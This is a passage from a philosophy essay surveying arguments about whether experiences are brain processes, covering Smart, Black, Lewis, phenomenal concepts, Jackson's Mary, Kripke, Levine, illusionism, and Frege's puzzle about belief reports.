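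Smart called the words in the first half of the paraphrase topic-neutral. He took the term from Ryle, who used it for words such as "if", "not" and "because", which give no clue to the subject of a conversation. Smart meant, more narrowly, that words such as "going on" leave open whether the thing described is physical. If I say that someone is in the room, I may be talking about the doctor even if I have never heard of doctors. In the same way, the speaker may be talking about a brain process even if she knows nothing about brains. On this paraphrase, the process need not be yellowish-orange, because she is saying that having the after-image is *like* seeing an orange, and the experience of seeing an orange is not itself orange.

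### Max Black's objection

Smart needed the paraphrase to answer an objection he credited to the philosopher Max Black, the one he was least confident of having met. Tartaglia (2013), in *Conceptualizing physical consciousness*, traces the objection to the philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1925 Broad observed that it is reasonable to ask whether a movement of molecules is swift or slow but nonsensical to ask this about an awareness of a red patch. He concluded that even if the awareness and the movement were one thing, that thing would have two different characteristics. Smart confirmed to Tartaglia in 2009 that he had drawn on this passage, and explained that Black was the first to raise such an objection publicly against the identity theory.

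Block considers it one of the major arguments for dualism and sets it out in detail in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*. Applied to the after-image, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that having the after-image is identical with a certain brain process, B. People would have to discover this, because they could not work it out from the meanings of the words.
2. The sensation term and the brain term must therefore pick out the same thing in different ways. Otherwise, to say that the two are identical would be as uninformative as saying that B is B.
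3. A term picks something out by a property that the thing has. "The Morning Star" picks out Venus by its appearing in the morning, and "the Evening Star" by its appearing in the evening.
4. The sensation term therefore picks out B by some property other than those that neuroscientists use to identify it. The obvious candidate is how the experience feels.
5. A physicalist may reply that this felt property is physical too. But that is another identity that people would have to discover, so the same reasoning applies to it.
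6. The physicalist must therefore either repeat the reply for ever or admit that B has a non-physical property.

Admitting a non-physical property would make the physicalist a property dualist. Block adds that the argument works only for terms that pick out an experience by its feel. "The event that began at five o'clock" could also pick out the same experience, but no one suspects that beginning at five o'clock is a non-physical property.

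Smart replies that the sensation term picks out B by its likeness to what goes on when the speaker sees an orange, not by a felt property. A brain process could have that likeness as easily as a non-physical process could. The reply requires that people can report that two things are alike without being able to say how. Smart was not sure that they can, though people often notice a family likeness between two faces and cannot say what it consists in.

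Block, drawing on the philosopher Stephen White, argues that if the word picks out an experience by a topic-neutral property, as the reply holds, then its meaning can be stated without mentioning how anything feels. A physicalist who wanted to keep the feeling as part of the meaning cannot accept that. Chalmers, who is not a physicalist, thinks the paraphrase fails anyway. If "something is going on" covers any process, it includes the speaker's heartbeat, which also goes on when she sees an orange. If it covers only experiences, the paraphrase is accurate but relies on the notion of experience it was meant to avoid.

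Smart replied in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the speaker is talking about what *typically* goes on when she sees an orange. This excludes her heartbeat, since her heart beats at other times as well. But there may be unconscious early stages of visual processing that typically occur only when people see something orange. To exclude them, Smart would have to add that the speaker is aware of the process, and then explain awareness in topic-neutral terms too.

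In *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Polger thinks that physicalists do not need a perfect paraphrase of sensation words. He reads Black's objection as relying on an assumption common in the 1950s, that every expression has conditions that logically guarantee that it applies. Since the conditions for "after-image" are not those for any brain term, they seem to involve something non-physical. Polger rejects the assumption and follows Kripke, who argued that an identity can hold necessarily even though people have to discover it, as they discovered that water is H2O. On this view, physicalists can say that sensations are brain processes and leave the meanings of the words as a separate question.

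Polger also denies that Smart meant his formula as a translation. He argues that even if there were non-physical orange qualia, people could refer to them in topic-neutral words, for example as "a property like the property typically instantiated when I see an orange". A neutral translation would therefore not show that sensations are physical. Smart needed the claim that talk about sensations is already neutral, and the formula only explains what that means.

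Polger's reply works against anyone who demands logically sufficient conditions. But Block's version of the argument requires only that the word pick out the process by some property, even one that doesn't logically guarantee that the word applies. So physicalists still have to explain what connects "after-image" with this process rather than another.

### Definition by causal role

Lewis thought that words for sensations are defined by the typical causes and effects of the states they name. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, explains the idea with a combination lock for a bicycle chain. By definition, the lock is unlocked when it is in the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls it gently. Someone who takes the lock apart may find that setting the combination lines up the slots in a row of discs,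 and that this makes the lock open. For this lock, then, being unlocked is having the slots lined up.

On this account, the speaker is saying that she is in the state that looking at a yellowish-orange patch typically causes, and that typically inclines people to say they see one. She can be in that state without a patch, as she is here, because its typical causes only identify which state she is talking about. Lewis counted this as an advantage over behaviourism, which has trouble with a total paralytic who feels pain but cannot show it, and with a perfect actor who behaves as if in pain but never feels any.

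The Australian philosopher David Armstrong independently defined mental states in a similar way, but put more weight on their effects. He held that a mental state is primarily a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour", and that some mental states are also apt to be caused by a certain sort of stimulus.

Lewis presented his account as a generalisation of Smart's, but he thought Smart had conceded too quickly that his formula was not a translation. Comparing the speaker's state with the effect of a pinprick does not give the meaning of "I have a pain", since someone could learn the word "pain" without ever hearing about pins. Lewis thought this objection fails if damage to the skin replaces the pin. He also allowed the typical causes and effects of an experience to include other experiences. For instance, an experience is open to introspection because it reliably causes further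 experiences that are about it. This gives Smart a topic-neutral way to exclude the early stages of vision, provided that a physicalist can also explain what makes one state about another.

With this definition, Lewis argued from causal role to identity.

1. By definition, an experience is whatever state has certain typical causes and effects.
2. These effects include physical events, such as the speaker's saying that she sees an after-image.
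3. Physical events have only physical explanations, so nothing non-physical can bring them about.
4. Experiences are therefore physical states.
5. Neural states are the only physical states we know of that could have the right causes and effects.
6. Experiences are therefore neural states.

Smart had defended the identity of sensations with brain processes on grounds of simplicity. He thought that no experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences but experiences cause nothing physical, and that epiphenomenalism merely adds needless laws. Lewis made the stronger claim that the identity follows from his premises, so if they are true, no appeal to simplicity is needed.

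The argument depends on the words "by definition". Without them, an epiphenomenalist could agree that neural states have all the causes and effects in question, but add that the experience is something separate that accompanies them. Lewis replied that such an accompaniment would be like a "power on" light, which comes on whenever the motor runs but does not make it run. It might exist, but it could not be what people call an experience. This is a claim about what "experience" means, which neuroscience cannot establish.

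Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, suggests that mental words get their meanings from platitudes about the mind that everyone knows, such as that toothache is a kind of pain. He compares these words to the letters in a detective's story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. The listeners know nothing about X except what the story says he did. If they find out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively did what the story says X, Y and Z did, they have to conclude that X is Plum. Lewis did not think that anyone had ever introduced mental words in this way, only that they mean what they would have meant if someone had. He called this a working hypothesis and said that he had not tested it. His evidence was that many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible, and that the platitudes seem to be true by virtue of meaning.

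Someone who pays attention to an after-image can wonder whether the experience has any effects at all without seeming to contradict herself, whereas she would contradict herself if she wondered whether a murderer had ever killed anyone. Papineau makes this point in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, although he is a physicalist. He allows that there may be good arguments against epiphenomenalism, but he does not think it is a contradiction. If he is right, Lewis may have defined "after-image" in Chalmers's psychological sense, but people also have another way of thinking about their experiences.

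### Phenomenal concepts

Since the 1990s, many physicalists have accepted that people have phenomenal concepts, which pick out an experience by how it feels and do not describe its causes or effects. In the philosopher Brian Loar's influential account, a phenomenal concept refers to an experience directly, without relying on some further property that the experience happens to have. A person with such a concept can recognise an experience as another of *that* kind. When she reports the experience, she is saying that she is having one of that kind, and the kind may be a kind of brain process whether she knows it or not.

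Papineau has given two accounts of how phenomenal concepts work. In the first, they have the form "the experience: —", and the thinker fills the gap with an experience she is having or recalling, much as a writer puts a word in quotation marks to mention it. He later found two faults in this account. The day after seeing an after-image, someone might truly think "I am not having that experience now, or even imagining it", but the account makes this impossible because she would need to have or recall the experience to think the thought. The second fault concerns the general word "experience". If people get the general idea from thinking about particular experiences, they must already be able to think about those without it. If they get it from everyday psychology, it brings in the assumption that experiences affect behaviour, so epiphenomenalism, which denies this, becomes a contradiction.

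Papineau's revised account begins with ordinary perception. Someone who sees an unfamiliar bird in the garden stores a sensory template, which becomes active again when she sees or pictures the bird. What the template refers to depends largely on the kind of information she attaches to it. If she expects the bird's missing claw to be missing next time too, she is thinking about that particular bird. If she expects other such birds to have the same diet, she is thinking about the species. She can also attach other facts to it, for instance that what she is encountering stops when she shuts her eyes and goes fuzzy when she is tired. In that case, Papineau says, she is thinking about her experience of seeing the bird. An after-image fits this account well, since people soon learn that it moves with their eyes and fades. When she uses the template in this way, she has or recreates the experience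 in order to think about it. She can also keep a separate mental file on the experience, which lets her think the next day that she is not having it.

Papineau disagrees with Loar about recognition. Papineau thinks that people can be bad at recognising what one of their concepts refers to. Such mistakes would be impossible if a concept referred to whatever its owner would recognise as falling under it.

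Physicalists can use phenomenal concepts to answer Black without Smart's paraphrase. They deny that a term always needs a separate property to pick out its referent. Block supports this denial with the example of a man who learns the name "Paderewski" on two occasions and believes that he has heard of two people. He later forgets everything about them except that each was famous. He still has two concepts of one man, and he could be surprised to learn that the two are the same person, though he associates the same properties with both. His surprise comes from having two mental files and does not require the man to have two sets of properties. On this view, a speaker who learns that her after-image experience is process B is in much the same position.

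The example shows that two concepts *can* refer to one thing in this way, but it does not explain why a concept people acquire by having after-images should refer to the same thing as one they learn from neuroscience. *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* argues that Loar leaves this a mystery.

### Are phenomenal concepts neutral?

Tartaglia, a physicalist himself, thinks physicalists should never have accepted phenomenal concepts. In his view, philosophers since Descartes have treated appearances as a separate realm, so people who use these concepts think like dualists and misrepresent their experiences. He compares them to a child who thinks of a whale as a big fish. The child is thinking about whales but should stop thinking of them as fish, and adults should similarly drop the idea of a felt quality and keep an account like Smart's. He thinks the idea of a felt quality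 comes from a mistake. Someone who seems to see a red patch with her eyes closed is in a state like that of seeing something red, but she treats the redness, which would belong to an object if there were one, as a property of her experience.

One of Tartaglia's two arguments starts from the claim, which Kripke and the defenders of phenomenal concepts share, that a pain just is the way it appears to the person who has it. If the pain is also a process in the nerves, that process must itself be an appearance. But a scientist could explain completely what the process is without mentioning appearances. Tartaglia concludes that physicalists have to give up the claim that a pain is an appearance. In his other argument, he accepts that the man in Block's example has two concepts of one person, but points out that the man has them because he is confused. If phenomenal and physical concepts picked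 out the same property, having both would seem to be either a similar error or "nothing more than cognitive clutter".

Byrne (2016), in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent?*, replies that phenomenal concepts are "metaphysically neutral". A person acquires one by attending to an experience, and the concept refers to how that experience feels without representing it as physical or non-physical. The physical and the non-physical are complicated theoretical notions that took centuries to develop, and Byrne finds it hard to see how someone could acquire either just by attending to an after-image.

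Byrne accepts that scientists might describe the nerve process without mentioning appearances, but he denies that this is a problem. Scientists can leave out even an essential feature of something without getting it wrong. Some philosophers think, for example, that an animal could not have had different parents, yet a scientific account of that animal need not name them. Byrne adds that everything could be physical even if physics could not explain everything by itself. He also rejects the charge of confusion. Someone who has both concepts and does not realise that they refer to one thing is ignorant of a fact, but neither concept is defective. The man with two concepts of Paderewski has false beliefs, though they are reasonable given his evidence. Byrne asks why, if one of those concepts misrepresented Paderewski, the other would not do so too.

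I think Byrne has the better of the argument about misrepresentation. Tartaglia does have a reply to the claim of neutrality, that a phenomenal concept cannot be a bare "that". When the speaker thinks about her after-image, something must make it a thought about how things seem to her and not about the wall. He says she must be thinking of it as a subjective appearance, and that this already tells her what it is. On Papineau's account, her thought is instead about the experience because of the sort of information she collects, for instance that the after-image moves with her eyes and soon fades, and she does not have to think of it as subjective. So her use of the concept is part of what connects it with the experience, which brings phenomenal concepts a little closer to Lewis's causal roles than their defenders usually suggest.

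As part of his defence, Byrne also accepts that scientists cannot explain why an experience feels as it does, even though he thinks the feeling is physical. He thinks phenomenal concepts account for this, and he counts that as a merit. An opponent of physicalism will say that this lack of an explanation is just what we would expect if the feeling were not physical.

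## The problem that experience poses for physicalism

Even a complete physical account of a toothache would seem to leave open why it hurts, or whether it feels like anything at all. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, contrasts this question with what he calls the easy problems, such as explaining how people tell stimuli apart, report on their own states and control their behaviour. Solving these may take a century, but each requires finding a mechanism that performs a certain function. The hard problem is to explain why performing these functions comes with any experience, and that question would remain even after all the mechanisms had been found.

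So far, this is only a point about what people can know or explain. To refute physicalism, its opponents must show that the difficulty comes from the world and not from the limits of human understanding. Frank Jackson and Saul Kripke argued that it does, while Joseph Levine drew a more cautious conclusion.

### Jackson's knowledge argument

Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, first imagined a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time, even if someone blindfolds him and shuffles them between sortings. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Physiologists could find out how his eyes and brain separate the wavelengths but still not know what the extra colour is like. If surgeons could give other people an optical system like Fred's, those people would expect to find out.

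Jackson's better-known example involves only ordinary colours. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the world on a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky, including the causal roles that functionalists use to define mental states. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the argument and its assumptions roughly as follows.

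1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical truths about colour vision.
2. When she leaves, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a truth that nobody could work out from the physical truths by reasoning alone.
4. If physicalism is true, a perfect reasoner who knows all the physical truths can work out every other truth about colour vision.
5. Physicalism is therefore false.

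Broad had made a similar argument in 1925. He claimed that an archangel with unlimited powers of reasoning, who knew all the chemistry of ammonia, still could not know how it smells. A physicalist could reply that the archangel would know. It is harder to say this about Mary, because she seems to find something out when she leaves the room, and a physicalist has to explain why.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. He thinks people underestimate how much someone who knew all the physical facts would know. Suppose her captors try to trick her with a blue banana. She could scan her own brain, see that it is in the state other people's brains are in when they see blue, and recognize the trick. But this shows only that she could name the experience correctly once she was having it, not that she knew in advance what it would be like.

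### Kripke's modal argument

Kripke's argument, which he first gave in lectures in 1970, depends on the idea of a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists. Names such as "Benjamin Franklin" are rigid. "The inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone other than Franklin might have invented them, so it is not a necessary truth that Franklin was the inventor of bifocals. But if two rigid designators refer to the same thing, they cannot refer to different things in any possible situation, so the identity holds necessarily.

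Smart and Place assumed that sensations are brain processes only contingently, so that the identity could have been false. As Polger explains, they believed that any necessary truth could be known without observation, and nobody could learn without observation that sensations are brain processes. Kripke showed that some necessary truths can be known only through observation. Physicists had to discover that heat is the motion of molecules, but given that it is true, it could not have been false. A physicalist can say the same about pain and a brain process, but must then hold that this identity could not have been false either. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke argues as follows, with "C-fibre firing" standing for whatever brain process the physicalist identifies with pain.

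1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are both rigid designators.
2. If pain is C-fibre firing, it is so necessarily, and neither could occur without the other.
3. It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without pain, and for pain to occur without C-fibres firing.
4. Unless physicalists can show that this apparent possibility is an illusion, it counts against the identity.
5. The explanation that shows it to be an illusion in the case of heat is not available for pain.
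6. There is therefore strong reason to think that pain is not C-fibre firing.

It also seems that heat might have turned out not to be the motion of molecules. But people originally identified heat by the sensation it gives them, and something else might have given them that sensation. Molecules might also have moved just as they do around creatures who felt no warmth. Both situations are possible, and it is easy to mistake them for situations in which heat is not molecular motion. The mistake is possible because heat is distinct from the sensation of heat.

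If we try the same explanation for pain, we have to imagine C-fibres firing without anyone feeling the firing as pain. But that is C-fibre firing without pain, since a pain that does not feel like pain is not a pain. There is no sensation distinct from the pain that could have misled us. Kripke illustrates the contrast by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to set molecules moving, and a fire will then be hot even if nobody is near it. Creating beings who feel warm beside the fire is a separate task. To create C-fibre firing, God only has to make creatures with C-fibres and stimulate them. Yet it seems that He would have to do something more to make them feel the stimulation as pain and not as a tickle, or as nothing. If He really would, pain and C-fibre stimulation are not the same thing.

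If Lewis is right to define pain by its causal role, a brain state that is a pain might have played a different role, and so might have existed without being a pain. Kripke thought this absurd. Benjamin Franklin could have lived without inventing bifocals, but it is very hard to believe that last year's toothache could have existed without being a sensation. Lewis can answer that "pain" works more like "the inventor of bifocals" than like "Franklin", and refers to whatever happens to play the role, in which case the dispute is about what the word "pain" means.

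Polger argues that Kripke begs the question by asserting that pain and C-fibre firing could occur without each other, since anyone who thinks that pain is necessarily C-fibre firing already denies this. That is a fair objection to the bare assertion, but Kripke also supports it by arguing that the usual way of explaining away an appearance of possibility fails for pain. Polger doubts that identity theorists owe any explanation of the appearance, because their theory is about what sensations are and not about how things seem. But if their theory is true, something impossible seems possible to almost everyone, and the theory would be better with an explanation of why.

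Polger also says that he and others have offered alternative explanations of why pain and C-fibre firing seem separable. The most popular uses phenomenal concepts. If people think about pain by how it feels and about C-fibre firing through anatomy, they will be able to imagine one without the other even if the two are identical. The two would then seem separable whether or not they are identical, so this appearance is not evidence against the identity. Kripke allowed that physicalists might have replies he had not considered.

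### Levine's explanatory gap

In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) thought a physicalist could in the end insist on the identity and tolerate the appearance that it might have been false. But he thought Kripke's intuition should still trouble physicalists, and he rebuilt the argument around explanation.

1. Before anyone knew what heat was, people's idea of it was entirely an idea of its causal role, such as making mercury expand and some gases rise.
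2. Physics and chemistry make it intelligible how moving molecules could play that role, so nothing about heat remains unexplained.
3. People's idea of pain includes a causal role, such as warning of damage, but also includes how pain feels.
4. Facts about C-fibres may explain how the role is played, but they do not make it intelligible why C-fibre firing should feel like pain.
5. The claim that pain is C-fibre firing therefore leaves a gap in explanation that the claim about heat does not.

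Levine illustrates the gap with colour. Scientists can describe what happens in the eye and brain when someone looks at a ripe apple or a cucumber. But it seems just as easy to imagine the same two processes with the colour experiences swapped. Levine does not conclude that physicalism is false, because pain may well be C-fibre firing even if nobody can understand why.

One could object that every explanation stops somewhere. The strength of gravity depends on a constant that, as far as Levine knew, physicists could not derive from anything more basic, and he did not see this as a defect. He replies that it is reasonable to find unexplained facts at the bottom level of physics but odd to find them only in highly organised things like brains. He thinks a physicalist should expect some physical mechanism to make every phenomenon in such things intelligible. Not all physicalists accept this.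 In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, they are committed to the claim that the physical facts necessitate all the others, which does not obviously require that anyone can see why.

The gap also makes it hard to know which identity is true. Suppose that aliens behave as humans do when hurt, but have a hydraulic nervous system with valves in place of C-fibres. If pain is C-fibre firing, the aliens feel no pain. If pain is either C-fibre firing or the opening of these valves, they feel it too. Both hypotheses fit everything known about humans, and Levine asks what evidence could decide between them. If scientists knew which feature of C-fibres explains the feeling of pain, they could check whether the valves share it.

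Functionalists face the same difficulty, although they define pain by its role. Block imagined the whole population of China organised to play the role of a mind in pain. It seems possible that the nation would feel nothing, and it still makes sense to ask why playing the role should hurt. Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* reports that Levine's later work moved away from physicalism towards strong emergentism, the view that experience is something fundamental that arises in complex systems.

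### Abilities instead of facts

Lewis accepted that no lesson in physics or physiology could teach Mary what it is like to see red. His own example was Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread whose taste nobody can know without trying it (or having the memory artificially implanted). In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) argued that the person who tries it gains abilities rather than information. She can now recognise the taste, imagine it, and use that imagining to predict what she would do, such as whether she would ask for more Vegemite ice cream. On this view, Mary before she sees red is like someone who has read every book on cycling but cannot yet ride a bicycle.

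Lewis also compared people to a device that stores information and can recognise patterns, but must encounter a pattern before it can make the template it needs to recognise it. Given a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, the device lacks the ability to recognise the pattern but no information about it. The comparison explains how someone could know everything about a thing and still not recognise it, but it does not show that Mary is in this position. A printed pattern is only an arrangement of marks, so a full description of the marks leaves nothing out, but the dispute about Mary is over whether a full physical description of seeing red leaves anything out.

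Brian Loar objected that people can reason with what Mary learns. She can think, "If seeing red is like *this*, then it is not like *that*", and it is hard to see how an ability could be the "if" part of a thought. Other critics argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case, although *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* suggests that Lewis could answer them.

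Coleman (2009), in *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten*, grants that Mary gains only abilities and asks whether this helps physicalism. Lewis conceded that some abilities, such as being able to open a combination lock, consist purely of having information. Physicalists therefore have to show that Mary's abilities are not of this kind, and they usually compare them with riding a bicycle. But a beginner on a bicycle learns by noticing how it feels to topple and to be steady. If Mary learns a fact when she finds out what red is like, so does the cyclist when she finds out what toppling is like. The comparison therefore cannot settle whether Mary learns a fact. Coleman reports that most defenders of physicalism had by then turned to other replies.

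### Identities that nobody can deduce

Many physicalists accept that Mary learns a truth but deny that physicalism implies she could have worked it out beforehand. They compare the link between brain and experience to "water is H2O", which is necessary but a posteriori, meaning that people can know it only through observation. On their view, the physical facts settle how everything feels, but reasoning from those facts alone cannot reveal it. Mary already knew the fact under a physical description, and when she sees red she comes to know it under another. They likewise hold that people can imagine zombies, beings physically identical to us but without experience, even though zombies could not exist.

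Jackson replied that water is not a good precedent. Someone who knows only that H2O covers most of the planet cannot deduce that water does. But if she is also told that H2O fills the lakes and rivers, looks clear, has little taste and is what people call "water", she can deduce it. The first deduction fails only because it leaves out part of the physical account. If physicalism is true, he thought, a complete physical account should let someone deduce the facts about experience too.

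Chalmers develops the complaint by arguing that, in cases other than consciousness, the only connecting principles that we cannot derive from anything more basic are fundamental laws of nature. On his view, a physicalist who says that an experience is a certain brain state, and that nothing explains why, is relying on a principle with the status of a law and calling it an identity to keep physicalism. Papineau and others reply that identities do not need explaining. For example, Cicero is Tully, so it makes no sense to ask why Cicero went everywhere Tully went. Block and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker reply that we cannot deduce the facts about water from physics either.

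Papineau's point is good, but the question about pain remains. Someone who learns that Cicero is Tully stops wondering why the two were always together, but someone who learns that pain is C-fibre firing usually goes on wondering why the firing hurts. Physicalists of this kind can say that she goes on wondering because of the special way she thinks about pain. This reply keeps their physicalism consistent and is enough to block Jackson's and Kripke's arguments. It leaves Levine's gap open, which many of them accept.

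### Illusionism

All of these arguments assume that experiences have felt qualities. The philosopher Keith Frankish, following Dennett, denies this. His *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) compares the problem to a report that somebody can move objects with his mind. One could revise physics to allow for it, try to explain it using known forces, or conclude that it is a trick and find out how the trick works. Dualists take the first approach to experience, most physicalists take the second, and illusionists take the third. Illusionists hold that sensory states have only physical properties, some of which people misrepresent as felt qualities when they introspect.

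Many physicalists hold a weaker view, that felt qualities exist but only appear to be private and indescribable. Frankish doubts that this view is stable. He thinks that if the qualities are more than whatever triggers the illusion, they will be as hard to explain as before, and if they are not, it is misleading to say that they exist. Illusionists accept that people are in pain and see red, but deny that these states have the kind of felt quality that Mary supposedly learns about. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2024) describes them as holding that nothing mysterious prevents a solution to the hard problem, because people are simply deluded in believing that such qualities exist.

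Dennett compares consciousness to a computer screen, whose icons and folders correspond only loosely to what happens in the machine but let people control it without understanding it. He adds that the comparison is limited because nobody sits inside the brain watching a screen. This limit matters because an illusion usually involves an experience. When a stick looks bent in water, the viewer has an experience of a bent stick. If the illusion of pain were itself a painful experience, illusionists would have explained nothing. Frankish therefore says that they have to explain the illusion through what people represent and are disposed to judge, without appealing to feeling. He calls this the illusion problem. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, tries to solve it by arguing that people draw mistaken unconscious inferences about their own sensory states, partly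 because they take their introspective judgements to be infallible.

Illusionists thus use intentional vocabulary to deal with the problem that phenomenal vocabulary poses, so they need a physical account of representing, judging and being mistaken. Chalmers notes that the strategy works only if the beliefs involved can be explained by their functions, and he doubts that beliefs about consciousness can be. He also thinks that illusionists deny something obvious and would need extremely strong arguments to justify doing so. He concedes that explaining why people say they are conscious would remove one reason for believing that other people are, but he thinks that each person would still have a reason to believe that she herself is conscious.

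In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that physicalists have to be illusionists, but he rejects physicalism. He objects that, if physicalist illusionism is true, people have no rational basis for their inclinations to judge that they are conscious. An illusionist may accept this. A harder problem for the illusionist is that our knowledge of the physical world also seems to begin with how things appear to us.

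Illusionism has considerably influenced the debate, but Frankish described it as a minority position in 2016. Chalmers had reported in 2003 that even among materialists, only a distinct minority denied that there was a hard problem. In 2024, Frankish responded to critics who think illusionism undermines ethics by removing what gives consciousness its value. He agreed that such a consequence should make illusionists hesitate.

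### Jackson's change of mind

Jackson himself became a physicalist in the late 1990s. He still held that physicalists must be able to deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts, but he now thought that they could. He did not adopt the view that Mary could know the truth about red only under another description. He changed his mind by considering how Mary comes to know what red is like. In *Postscript on Qualia*, Jackson points out that the change in her has a purely physical explanation, involving light, her eyes and her brain. He proposes the rough rule that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of the causes of those opinions requires. By this rule, Mary should not believe that she has learned about anything non-physical.

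He had once answered this kind of worry with an example about newspapers. A report in one newspaper can be good evidence for a similar report in another, though neither causes the other, because the same event caused both. In the same way, a physical state might be good evidence of a felt quality that has no physical effects. He later decided that the example did not help, because people rely on the effects newspapers have had on them to know that newspapers report the same events, and a felt quality with no physical effects could not be known in this way. Defenders of the original argument can reply that people know their experiences simply by having them, not through their effects.

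Jackson also tried to explain why it seems so clear that Mary learns something new. Relational information, such as whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, normally has to be pieced together from many facts. On the view he now favours, seeing red is a way of representing things, and it gives Mary complicated relational information all at once. People usually get information that quickly only about simple features, such as an object's being round. Mary therefore thinks she has discovered a simple quality, and since it is plainly not a physical one, she takes it to be something extra. Jackson combined this explanation with Lewis's claim that she gains abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear why he needs both, and cites Torin Alter's suggestion that the knowledge argument could be restated in terms of representation without losing its force.

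### What Mary would know about beliefs

Jackson directed his argument at states with felt qualities, such as pains, itches and the taste of a lemon, and his examples do not include the belief that a train is late. If Mary, still in her room, received a complete physical account of a man on a station platform who has this belief, it is not obvious that she would be missing anything. She has never seen red, but she has had plenty of beliefs, and she knows what trains are and what it means for them to be late. If she could not work out what he believes, it would not be because she lacked some experience.

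The claim that she *could* work it out, however, rests on several assumptions. One is that her account covers more than the man's brain. Many philosophers accept externalism about content, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so Mary would need to know about the station, the timetable and how he learned the word "train". Jackson's description of Fred allows for this, since it counts his history and his relations to other people among the physical facts about him.

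Facts about belief must also follow from these physical facts in a way that Mary can see. They will if what makes something a belief about trains is its role in the man's reasoning and behaviour, together with his connections to actual trains. If something else makes it one, she could know where he walks, what he says and how each of his neurons fires, and still not know which of several beliefs he has. Kripke raised a similar problem about meaning, and that problem does not depend on how anything feels.

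One must also assume that belief does not require consciousness. Some philosophers think that only a conscious being really believes anything. If they are right, Mary has to know that the man is conscious before she can know what he believes. An opponent of physicalism will say that she cannot deduce that he is conscious, since a zombie on the same platform would have the same brain and the same surroundings. If belief requires consciousness, then, the problem of experience is also a problem about belief.

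Finally, the belief must not be about how an experience feels. Mary can know that the man believes tomatoes are red, because she can use "red" with other people's help, as Smart's colour-blind person does. But suppose he looks at a sunset and thinks, "So that is what red is like." On the view that Mary lacks a fact about red, she seems unable to grasp this belief fully, because she cannot think about the quality he has in mind. She can still know that he has a belief about his experience, and she can know what it will lead him to say.

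Conscious thought is a less clear case. Chalmers says there is something it is like to think that one is late. If he is right, one could argue that a scientist who had never had a conscious thought would learn something from her first. But she would learn how it feels to have the thought, which is a different question from what the thought is about.

Kripke's argument is also harder to apply to belief. It depends on there being no difference between being in pain and seeming to oneself to be in pain. People can be wrong about what they believe, like the man who says he trusts his business partner. Something could seem to him to be the belief that his partner is honest without being that belief. If a brain state turned out to be a belief, a physicalist could use this difference to explain why it seemed possible to have one without the other, much as Kripke did with heat.

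Levine's explanatory gap arises only where people's idea of something includes more than its causal role. If the idea of believing that the train is late covers only what typically causes that state and what it leads people to do, an account of the mechanism would fully explain the belief. Someone who suspects that such an account would still be incomplete is probably wondering how anything in a person's head could be about a train, rather than how the belief feels.

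## What sentences about belief and desire mean

The suspicion that nothing in a person's head could be about a train comes in good part from grammar. The sentence "She believes that the train is late" seems to relate a woman to something she believes, which raises the question of what that thing is. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through a puzzle that the German logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. They usually illustrate the puzzle with Superman, pretending that the stories are true.

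### Two inferences that fail

Lois Lane works with a reporter called Clark Kent and admires a hero called Superman, but does not know that they are the same man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* sets out the inference that creates the problem.

1. Superman is Clark Kent.
2. Lois believes that Superman can fly.
3. Therefore, Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The inference replaces one name with another name for the same thing, as Chisholm did with his descriptions of Eisenhower. The rule that allows this usually works. Istanbul is Constantinople and straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. In Lois's case, the rule seems to take us from two truths to a falsehood. Her ignorance of the first premise explains why she would not draw the conclusion herself, but it does not solve the problem, because the rule is supposed to preserve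 truth whatever she knows.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives an argument that the conclusion really is false, based on Kripke's principle that people believe what they sincerely and reflectively accept in words they understand. Lois accepts "Clark Kent cannot fly", so she believes that he cannot. If she also believed that he can, she would be contradicting herself. But she does not seem irrational, because she could not find her mistake just by thinking harder.

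A different inference fails for desire. If Cleopatra kissed Caesar, there is someone whom Cleopatra kissed. But if a child wants a unicorn, it does not follow that there is a unicorn the child wants, because there are no unicorns. The rule that fails here, which logicians call existential generalisation, takes us from a statement about a thing to the conclusion that there is such a thing.

Some philosophers defend the rule even here. Alexius Meinong, a student of Brentano's, held that there are objects that do not exist, and a unicorn could be one. Bertrand Russell objected that this view also allows round squares, which geometry rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* describes later versions that avoid Russell's objection, including one that treats fictional things as abstract objects. None of them seems to fit the child very well, because she may want a unicorn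 without wanting any particular one, and then there is no non-existent unicorn that she wants either.

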